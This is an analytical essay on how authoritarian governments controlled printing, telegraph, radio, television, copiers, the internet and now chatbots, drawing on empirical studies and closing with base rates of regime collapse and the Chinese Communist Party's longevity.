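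It is doubtful that any sultan banned printing. Many histories cite edicts of 1485 and 1515, the second supposedly threatening printers with death, but nobody has found either text. According to Blair (2023), the historian Kathryn Schwartz traced the story to a 1584 French book by André Thevet, an unreliable traveller who knew no Arabic. Schwartz found only two decrees on printing issued by sultans. One, from 1588, protected European merchants who sold Arabic books in the empire. The other, from 1727, allowed İbrahim Müteferrika, a convert to Islam, to print in Istanbul. Coşgel and his co-authors accept that the edicts are doubtful, but they infer that printing had been severely restricted in some way, because the 1727 decree compares it to a bride who will be unveiled and not hidden again.

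Even with any ban gone, Müteferrika and his successors printed only 33 books in the rest of the eighteenth century, which suggests that a ban had not been the main obstacle. Perhaps 2 or 3 percent of the population could read even in 1800, and those who could were used to manuscripts. But Müteferrika's licence excluded religious subjects, which probably had the most buyers, and the government kept that exclusion until 1802. In the 1840s Ottoman presses published about 400 books, nearly a third of them religious.

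Scholars also took part in printing. *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023) shows that the licence appointed three judges to check Müteferrika's books for mistakes, and that senior scholars later revived his press and ran it. Perhaps they had never felt threatened, or perhaps the licence removed the threat by putting them in charge. If Coşgel and his co-authors are right, the restrictions deprived the empire of cheap books for more than two centuries, but this mostly harmed readers and did the sultan little harm, which would help to explain why the restrictions lasted.

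### The telegraph in late Qing China

Western governments began asking to build telegraph lines in China in 1861, and the Qing dynasty put them off for 20 years. *Historicizing Online Politics* (2006), by the anthropologist Zhou Yongming, attributes the delay more to a calculation about profit and control than to the causes historians used to cite, such as Confucian contempt for gadgets or villagers' fear that the poles would disturb the spirits of the landscape. As Meng Bingchun's 2009 review of the book explains, the court at first underestimated what it could gain and feared diplomatic disputes it could not contain. When Japan sent troops to Taiwan in 1874, the court realised how badly it needed fast news from the coast. In 1881 it opened a network under Chinese control.

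Economists have since estimated some of the economic harm from the delay. Hao, Li and Nye (2021), in *Wiring China*, compared pairs of prefectures linked by telegraph with pairs not yet linked, and found that a link narrowed the gap in grain prices by 6.6 percentage points. Using a similar method, Hao and Wang (2025), in *Telegraph and capital market integration*, found that a link narrowed the gap in interest rates by 1.27 points. These estimates are sound only if the lines arrived for reasons unrelated to trade. The lines were mostly built for military purposes, according to *Telegraph, Media, and State Information Capacity* (2025), which supports that assumption, but soldiers and their supplies may have brought trade along the same routes.

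*The Wire* describes how the telegraph network let Beijing and its provincial governors communicate much faster than by courier. The court gave official messages priority and sometimes ordered operators to hold back telegrams it disliked. But a Danish company had operated an undersea cable between Shanghai and Hong Kong since 1871, so wealthy people on the coast could avoid the official lines. Critics of the court also began sending "public telegrams", uncoded messages to many recipients at once, which newspapers then printed. When the Empress Dowager Cixi planned to depose the Guangxu emperor, public telegrams from members of the gentry helped dissuade her.

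In June 1900 the court lost control of the telegraph network, which the dynasty had built to command distant officials. Cixi had backed the Boxers, a movement that was attacking foreigners, and declared war on the foreign powers. Sheng Xuanhuai, who ran the telegraph administration, used his position to organise the governors of the south-eastern provinces. They refused to fight and made their own arrangements with the foreign consuls. The governors kept one another informed by telegraph, and at times withheld the full facts from the public and the court. In January 1912, during the revolution that ended the dynasty, more than 40 army commanders telegraphed a demand for a republic. The child emperor abdicated the next month.

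The telegraph's role was limited. Yoon (2013), in *Dashed Expectations*, argues that the service was too slow, expensive and insecure to become a popular means of communication, and some foreign diplomats complained of messages that took weeks. The telegraph helped the governors of 1900 act together, but their power to refuse came from having their own troops and tax revenue, and they had good reason to think that the war was hopeless.

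### Radio in Germany and Rwanda

The political content of German radio changed twice within four years, so researchers can separate the effect of the medium from the effect of whoever controlled it. Before 1929 the stations mostly avoided politics. Then the government of the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, began to broadcast messages in its own favor and kept the Nazis almost entirely off the air. After Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, he spoke on the radio 16 times in five weeks.

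Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, calculated radio signal strength in each of 958 districts from the position and power of the transmitters. They then compared how the Nazi vote changed in districts with good and poor reception.

| Election | Political content of radio | Nazi vote | Estimated vote without radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | For the government, with the Nazis excluded | 18.2% | 22.3% |
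| March 1933 | For the Nazis, with most rivals excluded | 43.9% | 41.0% |

Reception was best in and around the big cities, which differed from villages in many other ways that might explain the apparent effect of radio. Adena and her co-authors answer that reception was unrelated to outcomes from before political broadcasts began, and that their results hold when they follow the same districts over time. Some historians remain sceptical. Clemens Zimmermann, for example, thinks the boasts of Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, misled later scholars about radio's influence. The estimates partly support him, since radio accounts for about a quarter of the Nazis' gains between November 1932 and March 1933, when they also arrested Communist leaders and attacked Social Democratic meetings.

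Ministers of the Weimar Republic made it easier for Hitler to control radio. In the second half of 1932 they put the regional stations under the interior ministry and reserved an hour a day for government speeches. They meant to strengthen the existing government, but Hitler inherited this system within months.

Once the Nazis were secure, their broadcasts did not persuade everyone. In towns with a long history of antisemitism, which the study measures partly by massacres of Jews during the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, better radio reception was associated with more deportations of Jews and more antisemitic letters to a Nazi newspaper. In towns that had a Jewish community but no such history, better reception was associated with fewer of both. If listeners had only learned from the radio what they could do without punishment, it should not have reduced antisemitic acts anywhere. Some listeners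 apparently disliked the message and turned further against it.

Radio probably did more direct harm in Rwanda. In about 100 days in 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority led the killing of at least half a million people, most of them from the Tutsi minority. RTLM, a private station with close ties to the ruling circle, encouraged the killing. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott compared how many people were later prosecuted for the violence in villages with good reception and in nearby villages where hills blocked the signal. He attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly a tenth of the total, to the station's broadcasts. Much of the militia violence they caused happened in villages neighbouring those with the best reception.

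Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of who took part, because local courts relied heavily on what neighbours said about one another. When the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed convicted killers, most described being recruited face to face and did not say that the radio had moved them to kill. His finding and Yanagizawa-Drott's could both be right if the broadcasts mainly encouraged local organisers, who then went door to door. Even on Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, about nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without RTLM.

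### Western television in East Germany

East Germany's communist government could control its own television but not the transmitters across the border. It first tried to stop people from watching Western broadcasts, and in 1961 members of the party's youth league climbed on to roofs to turn or remove aerials that pointed west. The campaign was unpopular and did not last. By 1973 the country's leader, Erich Honecker, was saying publicly that people could switch Western television on or off as they liked.

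West German television did not reach the area around Dresden or the far north-east, where more than a tenth of East Germans lived. Other East Germans called the Dresden area the "valley of the clueless". *Opium for the Masses* (2009), by Holger Lutz Kern and Jens Hainmueller, uses an East German research institute's survey from the winter of 1988–89 to compare people in Dresden with people in districts that had reception. Their estimates suggest that watching Western television made people more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its government. Applications to emigrate were also more common around Dresden. Kern and Hainmueller think this is because East Germans watched mostly for entertainment, which made a dull and restricted life easier to bear.

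People questioned by an official institute had reason to hide their opinions, as Kuran's work on preference falsification predicts, but that would explain the result only if people with Western television lied more than people in Dresden did. Emigration applications are harder to dismiss, since people could lose their jobs for applying. A more serious objection is that almost everyone without reception lived in one of two corners of the country, so anything else unusual about Dresden could have produced the same pattern.

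The study also measured opinion in a quiet period. In a later article, Kern compared counties with and without Western television reception during the revolution of autumn 1989, and found that protest spread no faster or further in those with it. But Western radio reached Dresden too, and travellers carried news, so he could measure only what television added to these sources.

In *Sometimes Less Is More* (2020), Christian Gläßel and Katrin Paula found a clearer effect on what people thought of the state's own news. They used weekly surveys in which East Germans rated state television. In the late summer of 1989, state news hid or distorted the escape of thousands of East Germans to the West through Hungary, and its ratings suffered where viewers could compare it with Western reports. A low opinion of the news doesn't mean that someone will join a protest, but the finding shows how the fourth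 response can fail. Western television had been harmless, or even useful to the regime, until the regime urgently needed to conceal something.

Television may also have affected events on particular nights in ways that a comparison of counties would miss. Late on 9 November 1989 a West German news programme announced that the gates in the Berlin Wall were wide open, though most were still shut. Crowds had already been gathering at the crossings since the evening, and within about an hour of the broadcast the guards at Bornholmer Strasse let everyone through.

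### Copiers and computers in the Soviet Union

A broadcaster needs a transmitter, which a government can usually find. Copying is harder to control because one machine in any office can reproduce a forbidden text. Soviet institutions kept photocopiers in locked rooms, and staff needed permission to use them. In 1983 Romania made owners register their typewriters with the police and supply a sample of the type, so officers could trace anonymous leaflets.

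Soviet dissidents therefore copied banned writing by hand or on typewriters, a practice known as *samizdat*, or self-publishing. With carbon paper, a typist could make perhaps six legible copies at once. If each person who received one typed six more, the fourth round would produce about 1,300 copies, but each round might take weeks for a long book. A photocopier could make 1,300 copies of a short appeal in an afternoon. The controls did not stop *samizdat*, but they kept it slow and mostly confined to educated people in a few large cities.

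Restrictions on copying inconvenienced every laboratory and office that needed to copy a document. Computers made the problem worse because they could store and print text, so each one could serve as a small press. In 1985 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, argued that communist governments would have to choose between letting these technologies weaken their control and falling further behind. That autumn Soviet schools introduced a compulsory computing course, which most pupils had to take without a computer. Secrecy contributed to the shortage, but so did central planners' neglect of consumer electronics and Western restrictions on computer exports to the Soviet bloc.

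Mikhail Gorbachev loosened the controls because he wanted citizens to expose the officials obstructing his reforms. His government stopped jamming the BBC in 1987 and the American-funded Radio Liberty in 1988, eased the rules on photocopiers in 1989, and passed a law abolishing most censorship in 1990. People did criticise local officials, but they also wrote about Stalin's crimes and demanded independence for the Soviet republics.

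When hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, they closed most independent newspapers and took over television. Muscovites photocopied appeals by Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, and pasted them up in the metro. Even the state's evening news showed him standing on a tank, because journalists put the footage in a report and their superiors let it through. The coup collapsed in three days, mainly because military units would not storm the Russian parliament. The leaflets and the broadcast had helped bring out the crowd that the soldiers would have had to attack.

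### What control of the medium was worth

In each of these cases, a medium's effect depended heavily on who controlled it and on what people already believed. German radio hurt the Nazis while the republic controlled it and helped them after they took over. A government could also lose control of a medium to an enemy. Hitler gained control of the republic's stations when he was legally appointed chancellor, and Sheng used the Qing telegraph against the court's orders while still in his post.

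Foreigners often limited what a ruler could do. Governments that wanted to silence the Danish cable and the West German transmitters could not reach them. A ruler can still block most such foreign channels if he accepts the consequences. North Korea sells radios fixed to state stations and punishes people for altering them, as part of a wider isolation that has helped to keep the country poor.

None of these media seems to have saved or destroyed a regime alone. The two German estimates are a few percentage points each, enough to matter in a close election but little help against an army. Famous cases probably exaggerate even these small effects, because historians write about the telegrams and broadcasts that preceded dramatic events and ignore the thousands that changed nothing.

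### How far the comparison with AI goes

The comparison works best for chatbots, which are a medium as well as a tool. A government that decides what chatbots may say, as the Party does, has something like control of a radio station. Chatbots could also avoid one weakness of broadcasting, because they can talk differently to each user. Nazi radio sent the same words to people who welcomed them and people who were repelled by them.

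Print, telegraph, radio and television only carried messages. A ruler could telegraph a garrison an order to fire, but he still needed soldiers who were willing to do it. AI can already read and sort the messages it carries, and advanced AI could do the work of censors, tax officials and eventually soldiers. We can therefore learn little from these cases about what would happen if a ruler no longer needed the people who have so often refused to defend regimes. The sultans' experience with guns may be a better guide to that than their experience with printing.

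The sultans could also adopt guns while holding back printing because the two were separate inventions. With AI, the same model can help a police force and inform a dissident. The Party's chatbot rules partly separate these uses, because they cover only models offered to the public. This resembles the Ottoman licence, and should be easier to maintain while the most capable models run only in large data centres. Open-weight models are closer to the Soviet photocopier, because people can run them on their own computers.

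Earlier rulers also had more time to respond. The Qing court spent 20 years deciding whether to allow the telegraph, and East Germany's leaders took 12 years to go from removing antennas aimed at Western stations to publicly tolerating Western television. AI models improve substantially within months, so a government may have to choose its next response before it has seen the effects of its previous response.

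## How authoritarian governments met the internet and the mobile phone

Many people expected dictators to find the internet harder to manage than radio or television. In 1985 George Shultz argued that communist governments would have to loosen their control or fall behind, which became known as the "dictator's dilemma". Christopher Kedzie of RAND used that name in a 1997 study, which found that countries with more email connections tended to be more democratic, though free countries may simply have adopted email sooner. In 2000 Bill Clinton joked that China's efforts to control the internet were like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall. Berghel (2016), in *The Dictator's (False) Dilemma*, calls the dilemma "one of the more persistent Cold War memes" and questions whether rulers ever faced such a choice.

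Optimism about the internet peaked in early 2011. Tunisians shared videos of protests from their phones, Egyptians organised on Facebook, and both countries' presidents fell within a month of each other. That January, the Belarusian writer Evgeny Morozov challenged this optimism in *The Net Delusion*. He argued that the internet also made propaganda and surveillance easier, and he used the research on East German television to suggest that most people would go online for entertainment. Iran's government had already used the web against demonstrators after the 2009 protests, posting their photographs and asking the public to identify them.

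Later events fit Morozov's view better than the optimists'. Egypt's army took power in 2013, and Tunisia's president suspended parliament in 2021. But neither needed the internet to do this, and the best evidence against the dilemma comes from China.

### How China avoided the choice

China has more than 1.1 billion internet users and some of the world's largest internet companies, and the Party is still in power. It relies on several kinds of control, none of them complete.

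The Great Firewall, in operation since 2003, blocks foreign websites at the border. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, found that it blocked 9 of the top 20 news sites and 12 of the world's 100 most visited sites, including Google, YouTube and Facebook. Chinese companies offered substitutes for most of them, which gave most users little reason to miss the originals.

Inside the firewall, the government makes companies responsible for what their users post. A site that fails to remove forbidden material risks a fine or closure, so some sites have employed as many as 1,000 censors. Software also blocks posts containing banned words, but users find ways round it. For example, they mocked the official slogan of a "harmonious society" by writing "river crab", which sounds almost the same as "harmony" in Chinese.

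King, Pan and Roberts worked out what the human censors were looking for in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). In the first half of 2011, their computers downloaded posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before the censors could reach them, then checked repeatedly to see which had disappeared. About 13 percent of the posts were removed, most within a day.

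Posts connected with crowds were more likely to disappear, but harsh criticism of the government did not raise the risk. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of discussion. When a burst concerned a protest or somebody known for organising one, the share of posts deleted was on average 27 percentage points higher than at quieter times. When it concerned government policy or ordinary news, the share was slightly lower than usual. Censors deleted posts on both sides of an argument. They even removed a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation, which had set off panic buying in Zhejiang province after the Fukushima nuclear accident. The rumour was unrelated to the Party, but it had brought people into the streets without the Party's involvement.

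The study could not count posts that software blocked before they appeared or that people were afraid to write. *Dilemma of Criticism* notes that other scholars think the Party mainly bans news that threatens its legitimacy. The posts in the study also date from before Xi took power. In September 2013 China's highest court ruled that someone who posted a defamatory falsehood could go to prison for up to three years if 5,000 people viewed it or 500 reposted it. Police may therefore still visit the author of a critical post that stays online.

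The government also writes posts of its own. King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, studied emails leaked from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in south-eastern China. The emails contained 43,757 posts, nearly all from government offices. They found no sign that anybody received money for each post, although journalists and scholars had long believed that the government paid people half a yuan a time to argue with its critics, and called them the "50-cent party".

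Hardly any of the posts argued with anyone. About 80 percent were what the researchers call cheerleading, such as praise for China or for revolutionary martyrs. At 5.30 p.m. on the day of deadly riots in Shanshan, Xinjiang, the district office sent an email about them. By 8 p.m. it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and Xi's "China Dream".

Employees might have sent their bosses only their most cheerful work, so King and colleagues also looked at everything published by 498 of the accounts. Cheerleading fell to about half of the posts, but argument still made up only 6 percent. Their estimate that the government writes 448 million posts a year is less certain, because it assumes that all of China follows the pattern of one district. The motive is also less certain, since the timing suggests that officials wanted to change the subject, but the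 only goals stated in the emails are promoting unity and guiding opinion in emergencies.

### Why inconvenience was enough

Anyone in China could get past the firewall with a virtual private network (VPN), software that connects through a computer abroad. In 2015 some VPNs were free and others cost up to $25 a month, and the police mostly left their users alone. Even so, few people bothered to use one. In 2014 about 1.7 percent of internet users in Hong Kong, which is outside the firewall, posted on Twitter on a given day, compared with roughly 0.026 percent on the mainland.

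Chen and Yang tested whether cost kept students from visiting blocked foreign sites. They recruited more than 1,400 students at two elite Beijing universities, gave some of them free tools to bypass censorship for 18 months, and recorded which foreign sites they visited. Nearly half of those given the tools never used them, and the rest spent almost no time on blocked news sites.

Some of the students also received small payments over four months for correctly answering questions about news they could find on foreign sites. After the payments stopped, they still spent far more time on such sites than before. The American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) reports that when the *New York Times* covered the fiftieth anniversary of the Cultural Revolution, they read it for about nine minutes on average, compared with two for students who had only received free access.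 The paid students became more sceptical of the government, more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan on leaving China. At the end of the experiment, 23 percent paid to keep their access.

The students did not spread the news far. If a student knew about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that censorship would survive even if many more students had free access to the uncensored internet, but not if all of them were also encouraged to use it. Their subjects were unusually well educated, though. The experiment also measured opinions and intentions, so it does not show that better-informed students would protest.

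Low demand for blocked sites protects the firewall only while people are content with the sites it allows. On 29 September 2014, during large protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram, where millions of mainland Chinese shared photographs. About half stopped using it, and the other half got VPNs. One VPN app rose overnight from the 1,229th most downloaded in China to the sixth.

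A VPN that lets people reach Instagram also lets them reach other blocked sites. On the day China blocked Instagram, more than seven times as many people in mainland China joined Twitter as usual. Most wanted to follow singers and actors, but by their second day they were mentioning Hong Kong politics about as often as established users. Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the firewall blocked, including those about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, received about 160,000 extra views. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China*, found a similar effect when people looked for news of the virus.

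These episodes suggest that censorship works best when people barely notice it. They did not bring down the firewall, and Instagram is still blocked.

### Evidence that the internet weakens governments

The broadest evidence comes from *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2019). 3G was the first mobile network on which people could comfortably browse the web and watch videos. The researchers combined maps of its spread with surveys of about 840,000 people in 116 countries from 2008 to 2017, and compared regions of the same country that received 3G at different times. They checked the results using lightning, which damages equipment and so delays new networks for reasons unrelated to politics.

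In the average region, 39 percent of people gained 3G access over the decade. This lowered confidence in the national government by 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51 percent. The effect appeared only in countries that did not censor the internet, and it was larger where the government controlled newspapers and television. In the least corrupt countries, such as Denmark, approval rose, presumably because people learned that their government was better than they had thought.

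This is encouraging for the Party because it suggests that censorship removes the danger. But countries that censor differ from others in many ways, and people there may not answer pollsters honestly. A drop of 2.5 points is also small for a ruler who does not face elections.

Protest is a more direct threat, and it can grow even when opinion does not change. In December 2011 tens of thousands of Russians demonstrated against fraud in a parliamentary election. *Social media and protest participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2023) tests whether social media contributed, using an accident in how VKontakte (VK), Russia's version of Facebook, first spread. Its founder, Pavel Durov, first opened it to fellow students at his university in St Petersburg, who then invited friends from home. Cities that had sent more students there in Durov's years therefore had more VK users in 2011, while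 cities that had sent more a few years earlier or later did not.

By one estimate, a 10 percent increase in users of VK, a Russian social network, made a protest 4.6 percentage points more likely and increased the number of protesters by 19 percent. VK seems to have helped people who were already angry agree on a time and place. It did not turn people against the government and, if anything, slightly raised the pro-government vote.

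A later correction makes these figures less secure. The *Online Corrigendum* (2023) reports that the study used wrong coordinates for 58 of its 625 cities. With the right ones, the number of students hardly predicted VK use. The researchers attribute this to including each city's distance from both Moscow and St Petersburg, since the two distances are almost interchangeable. When they used driving distances instead, the results returned. That explanation is plausible, and cities that had sent more students in Durov's years still had more protests after the correction. But the size of the effect now depends on using driving distances, a choice the researchers made after finding the mistake.

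Simpler phones can help protesters too. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei studied the spread of 2G networks, which carried calls and text messages but little else, across Africa between 1998 and 2012. They also used lightning to separate the effect of phones from that of wealth or city life. Phones led to more protest during economic downturns, when more people had a grievance. But Guriev and colleagues found no sign that 2G lowered approval of governments. They suggest that a determined minority can organise by text message, whereas discontent spread to the wider public only with 3G. Journalists are more likely to hear of a protest if somebody there has a phone, which complicates any study of phones and protest.

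China is the hardest test of whether social media spreads protest, because its censors delete calls to gather. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2024), in *Social Media and Collective Action in China*, analysed 13.2 billion posts on Weibo. They measured how often people in each city reposted messages from every other city on subjects unrelated to protest, then checked whether protests spread along the same connections. To account for existing similarities between cities, they compared the pattern with the years before Weibo opened in 2009.

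Because of Weibo, a protest in one city made another protest elsewhere within two days about a third more likely, and a strike made another strike about a fifth more likely. The researchers estimate that in the largest one-week wave of protests in 2013, Weibo increased the share of China's population living in cities with protests from 6 percent to nearly 15 percent.

This seems to conflict with King and colleagues' finding that censors removed posts about protests, but the censors missed or tolerated a great many. About 4 million posts from 2009 to 2013 mentioned protests or strikes. These posts rarely gave a time or place. Most described what had caused an event and how people felt about it, which was apparently enough to encourage others. The government also had a reason to leave some of them up, because Beijing could learn from them where people were angry and which local officials were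 to blame.

The list of protests came from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster, which may have been more likely to hear about protests that people discussed online. Qin and colleagues tested for this and still found an effect. But their Weibo data end in 2013, and the Party has tightened its controls since.

### Shutdowns

A government that cannot filter the internet can switch it off. Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. The table includes an earlier case from Bangladesh because the government there fell.

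| Country and date | What the government cut | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh, July 2024 | Nearly all internet access, for about five days | The prime minister fled in August, after the army would not fire on crowds |
| Nepal, September 2025 | 26 social media platforms, for four days | The prime minister resigned |
| Afghanistan, September 2025 | Nearly all internet and phone service, for two days | The Taliban restored service and stayed in power |
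| Tanzania, October 2025 | Nearly all internet access, for about five days | Security forces killed protesters, and the president stayed in power |
| Uganda, January 2026 | Public internet access around an election | The president won a seventh term |
| Iran, January 2026 | Nearly all internet access and international calls, for weeks | Security forces crushed the protests |

Governments tend to cut the internet when they are already in trouble, so a list of shutdowns cannot show whether cutting access helps them. A shutdown can make it harder to organise, but it also makes everyone aware that something serious is happening. When Egypt cut almost all access for five days in January 2011, protests spread to more parts of Cairo, perhaps because people had to go outside to find out what was going on. President Hosni Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

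Iran has prepared for shutdowns more thoroughly than most countries. It has spent more than a decade building a domestic network that can keep banks and government services running without the global internet, and it gives some officials and journalists SIM cards with unfiltered access. In January 2026 the blackout hid the killing of protesters, which is one reason estimates of the death toll vary widely. Some Iranians got videos out through smuggled Starlink terminals, which connect directly to satellites. The authorities jammed the signals and searched homes for the dishes.

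Without such preparation, shutdowns are hard to sustain. The Taliban's shutdown disrupted flights and banking across Afghanistan and lasted only 48 hours. China cut off Xinjiang for about ten months after riots there in 2009, but it has never needed to cut off the whole country.

Nepal's ban most resembles the Instagram block. On 4 September 2025 the government blocked Facebook, WhatsApp, YouTube and other platforms that had not registered with it. Millions of Nepalis used them to talk to relatives working abroad. Many young people were already angry about videos of the luxurious lives of politicians' children. On 8 September the police killed 19 people during protests, and the government lifted the ban that night. The next day crowds burned the parliament building and the prime minister, K.P. Sharma Oli, resigned. Protesters used the chat platform Discord to discuss who should replace him,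 and the president appointed their favourite, the former chief justice Sushila Karki.

Nepal is a democracy, and the killings probably did more than the social media ban to bring Oli down, so his fall doesn't show that such a ban can topple a dictatorship. The regime also survived his departure. The constitution remained in place, and Nepalis elected a new parliament in March 2026. A dictator who resigns may face prison or death, so he has more reason than Oli did to keep shooting protesters.

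### More protest, but the same regime

Social media can increase protest substantially without making a regime much more likely to fall. Suppose a country has a 10 percent chance of a nationwide wave of protests in any year, and one wave in 20 ends the regime. Its yearly risk of falling this way is 0.5 percent. If social media doubles the frequency of protest, the risk rises to 1 percent. But if the government also learns to handle protests better, so that only one wave in 50 succeeds, the risk falls to 0.4 percent, even though protests are twice as frequent.

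Many protests do not aim to change the regime. Most protests in China are about grievances such as unpaid wages, pollution or seized land, and protesters often ask Beijing to overrule a local official. The Party can give the protesters some of what they want, arrest the organisers and learn which officials are causing trouble. Such protests become dangerous to the Party if they unite around a national demand. Qin and colleagues found that Weibo made this more likely, because a protest about corruption in one city could encourage one about the environment in another. So far, protests that spread this way have not forced a change of leaders.

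Crowds that gather quickly may also lack the organisation to negotiate or to keep protesting for months. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues that older movements built this organisation during the slow work of planning a march, which social media lets people skip.

Russia's government tightened its control after the protests of 2011. The protests faded in 2012, and the government raised the fines for unauthorised demonstrations. In 2014 Durov lost control of VK, a social network that had helped protesters, after refusing to give the security service data about Ukrainian protesters. VK passed to people friendlier to the government, much as German radio came under Nazi control in 1933. In August 2025 Russia restricted calls on WhatsApp and Telegram, and the next month it required sellers to install a state-backed messaging app, Max, on new phones.

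The outcome also depends on whether soldiers stay loyal, as it did before the internet. In October 2025 Madagascar's president fell after an elite army unit joined protests that young people had organised online over water and power cuts. Iran's security forces stayed loyal during far larger protests three months later.

### The same methods applied to chatbots

China now controls chatbots in much the way it controls websites. ChatGPT and its American rivals are unavailable there without a VPN, partly because the companies do not serve China. Chinese developers are responsible for their models' output and must register and test the models before offering them to the public.

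Jennifer Pan, who worked on the 2013 study of deleted posts, and Xu Xu published a comparison of Chinese and American models in 2026. They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 percent of them and one from Baidu refused 32 percent, while the American models refused fewer than 3 percent. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. Asking in English instead of Chinese made less difference than switching from a Chinese model to an American one, which suggests that the developers' choices matter more than the language of the training text.

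Chinese chatbots seem to face stricter rules than people did on China's internet in 2011. Censors then left up a good deal of criticism because it did not risk drawing a crowd. A private conversation with a chatbot cannot draw a crowd either, yet the models avoid questions about leaders and history as well as protest. One likely reason is that companies have to be more cautious when their own product writes the words and they cannot blame a user.

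Users can also infer from a refusal that there is something to hide, as they could from the Instagram block. They are less likely to notice when a short answer leaves out the important part. China's testing standard encourages such answers by failing models that refuse too often. In September 2025 the American testing centre CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Party claims about four times as often as American models did.

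The Party's writing can influence foreign chatbots too. Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang, Molly Roberts and colleagues found that articles from Chinese state media were common in a public collection of web pages used to train language models. American chatbots gave more favourable answers about China's government when people asked in Chinese. The Party probably did not plan this. It publishes a great deal of free text and removes much of what would contradict it, and developers everywhere collect the text that remains.

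Censoring a model may also make it worse at other work. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that a DeepSeek model wrote code with serious flaws about 19 percent of the time, and 27 percent of the time when the request mentioned that the code was for a customer in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought that training the model to avoid such subjects might have accidentally caused this. If so, the dictator's dilemma partly remains, though a few extra errors on politically sensitive requests would do the Party little harm.

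Open-weight models are harder to control. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 model that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. Anyone in China with access to a powerful enough computer could use it. But running the model takes more effort than installing a VPN, and nearly half of the students in Beijing did not use a VPN even when it was free.

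## How often regimes fall, and what surveillance has changed

Most of the evidence so far concerns protest and opinion. Judging whether AI keeps regimes in power also requires knowing how often they fell without it. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, is the standard count for autocracies. It lists 280 that held power at some time between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years, which is about what a 5 percent chance of falling each year would produce.

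In these data Iran has had two regimes since 1925, the shahs and then the clerics, though it has been an autocracy throughout. When a dictator lost power, his regime survived more than half the time. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

### Juntas, kings and ruling parties

A regime's risk of falling depends heavily on who rules. Military regimes had about a 13 percent chance of falling each year, while monarchies had about 2 percent. Party-run regimes typically lasted more than 20 years, which implies a yearly risk of around 3 percent.

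Coups, uprisings, rebellions and invasions ended more than 60 percent of the ruling-party regimes that fell, and more than 80 percent of those dominated by one man. The rest ended through elections or rule changes that insiders made. Nearly three quarters of these unforced endings led to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five of the forced ones.

A party's leaders also have less reason than a personal dictator to fight to the end. Among party leaders who fell with their regimes, 80 percent escaped exile, prison and death when democracy followed, compared with 36 percent when another autocracy took over. For personal dictators, the figures were 36 and 16 percent.

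Dictators have usually lost power to people close to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 dictators who fell by force or under pressure after the Second World War. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure for democracy removed 30, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16. Svolik counted leaders rather than regimes, and many coups replace a leader without ending the regime.

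Mass protests may account for more of the risk to regimes now than they did for most of that period. In *The Digital Dictators*, a 2020 essay, Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright calculated that coups ended about a third of the autocracies that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9 percent of those that fell from 2001 to 2017. In the later period, mass protests ended roughly twice as many autocracies as coups did. If that trend has continued, tools for controlling crowds protect a regime from more of its total risk than one would estimate from Svolik's figures.

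### The Party after 77 years

If regimes had a 3 percent risk of falling each year, only one in ten would last as long as the Party has, so the Party has been either lucky or sturdier than most. We can't tell which from its record alone. A regime with a 1 percent annual risk would have had a 46 percent chance of lasting this long, and one with a 4 percent annual risk would have had a 4 percent chance.

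The Chinese Communist Party may be sturdier than the typical autocracy because it came to power through revolution. Jean Lachapelle, Steven Levitsky, Lucan Way and Adam Casey studied all autocracies between 1900 and 2015 and found that those born in violent social revolution lasted unusually long. In a later book, Levitsky and Way reported that 71 percent of revolutionary regimes survived at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of the others. Those figures correspond to yearly risks of falling of about 1.1 and 5.4 percent.

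Levitsky and Way argue that revolution bound party and army together in China. Revolutions also destroy the landlords, churches and old officer corps that might have organised against the new rulers later. The theory fits China well, but it draws on only about 20 regimes. The men who fought in China's civil war are also nearly all dead, and their successors rose by holding office rather than by fighting.

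The Soviet Communist Party ruled for almost 74 years, from November 1917 to August 1991. Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI), which began under another name, governed for 71 years until 2000. The Chinese Communist Party had outlasted both by the end of 2023. Two cases cannot establish the natural limit of about 70 years that some commentators infer, and North Korea's ruling party has been in power since 1948.

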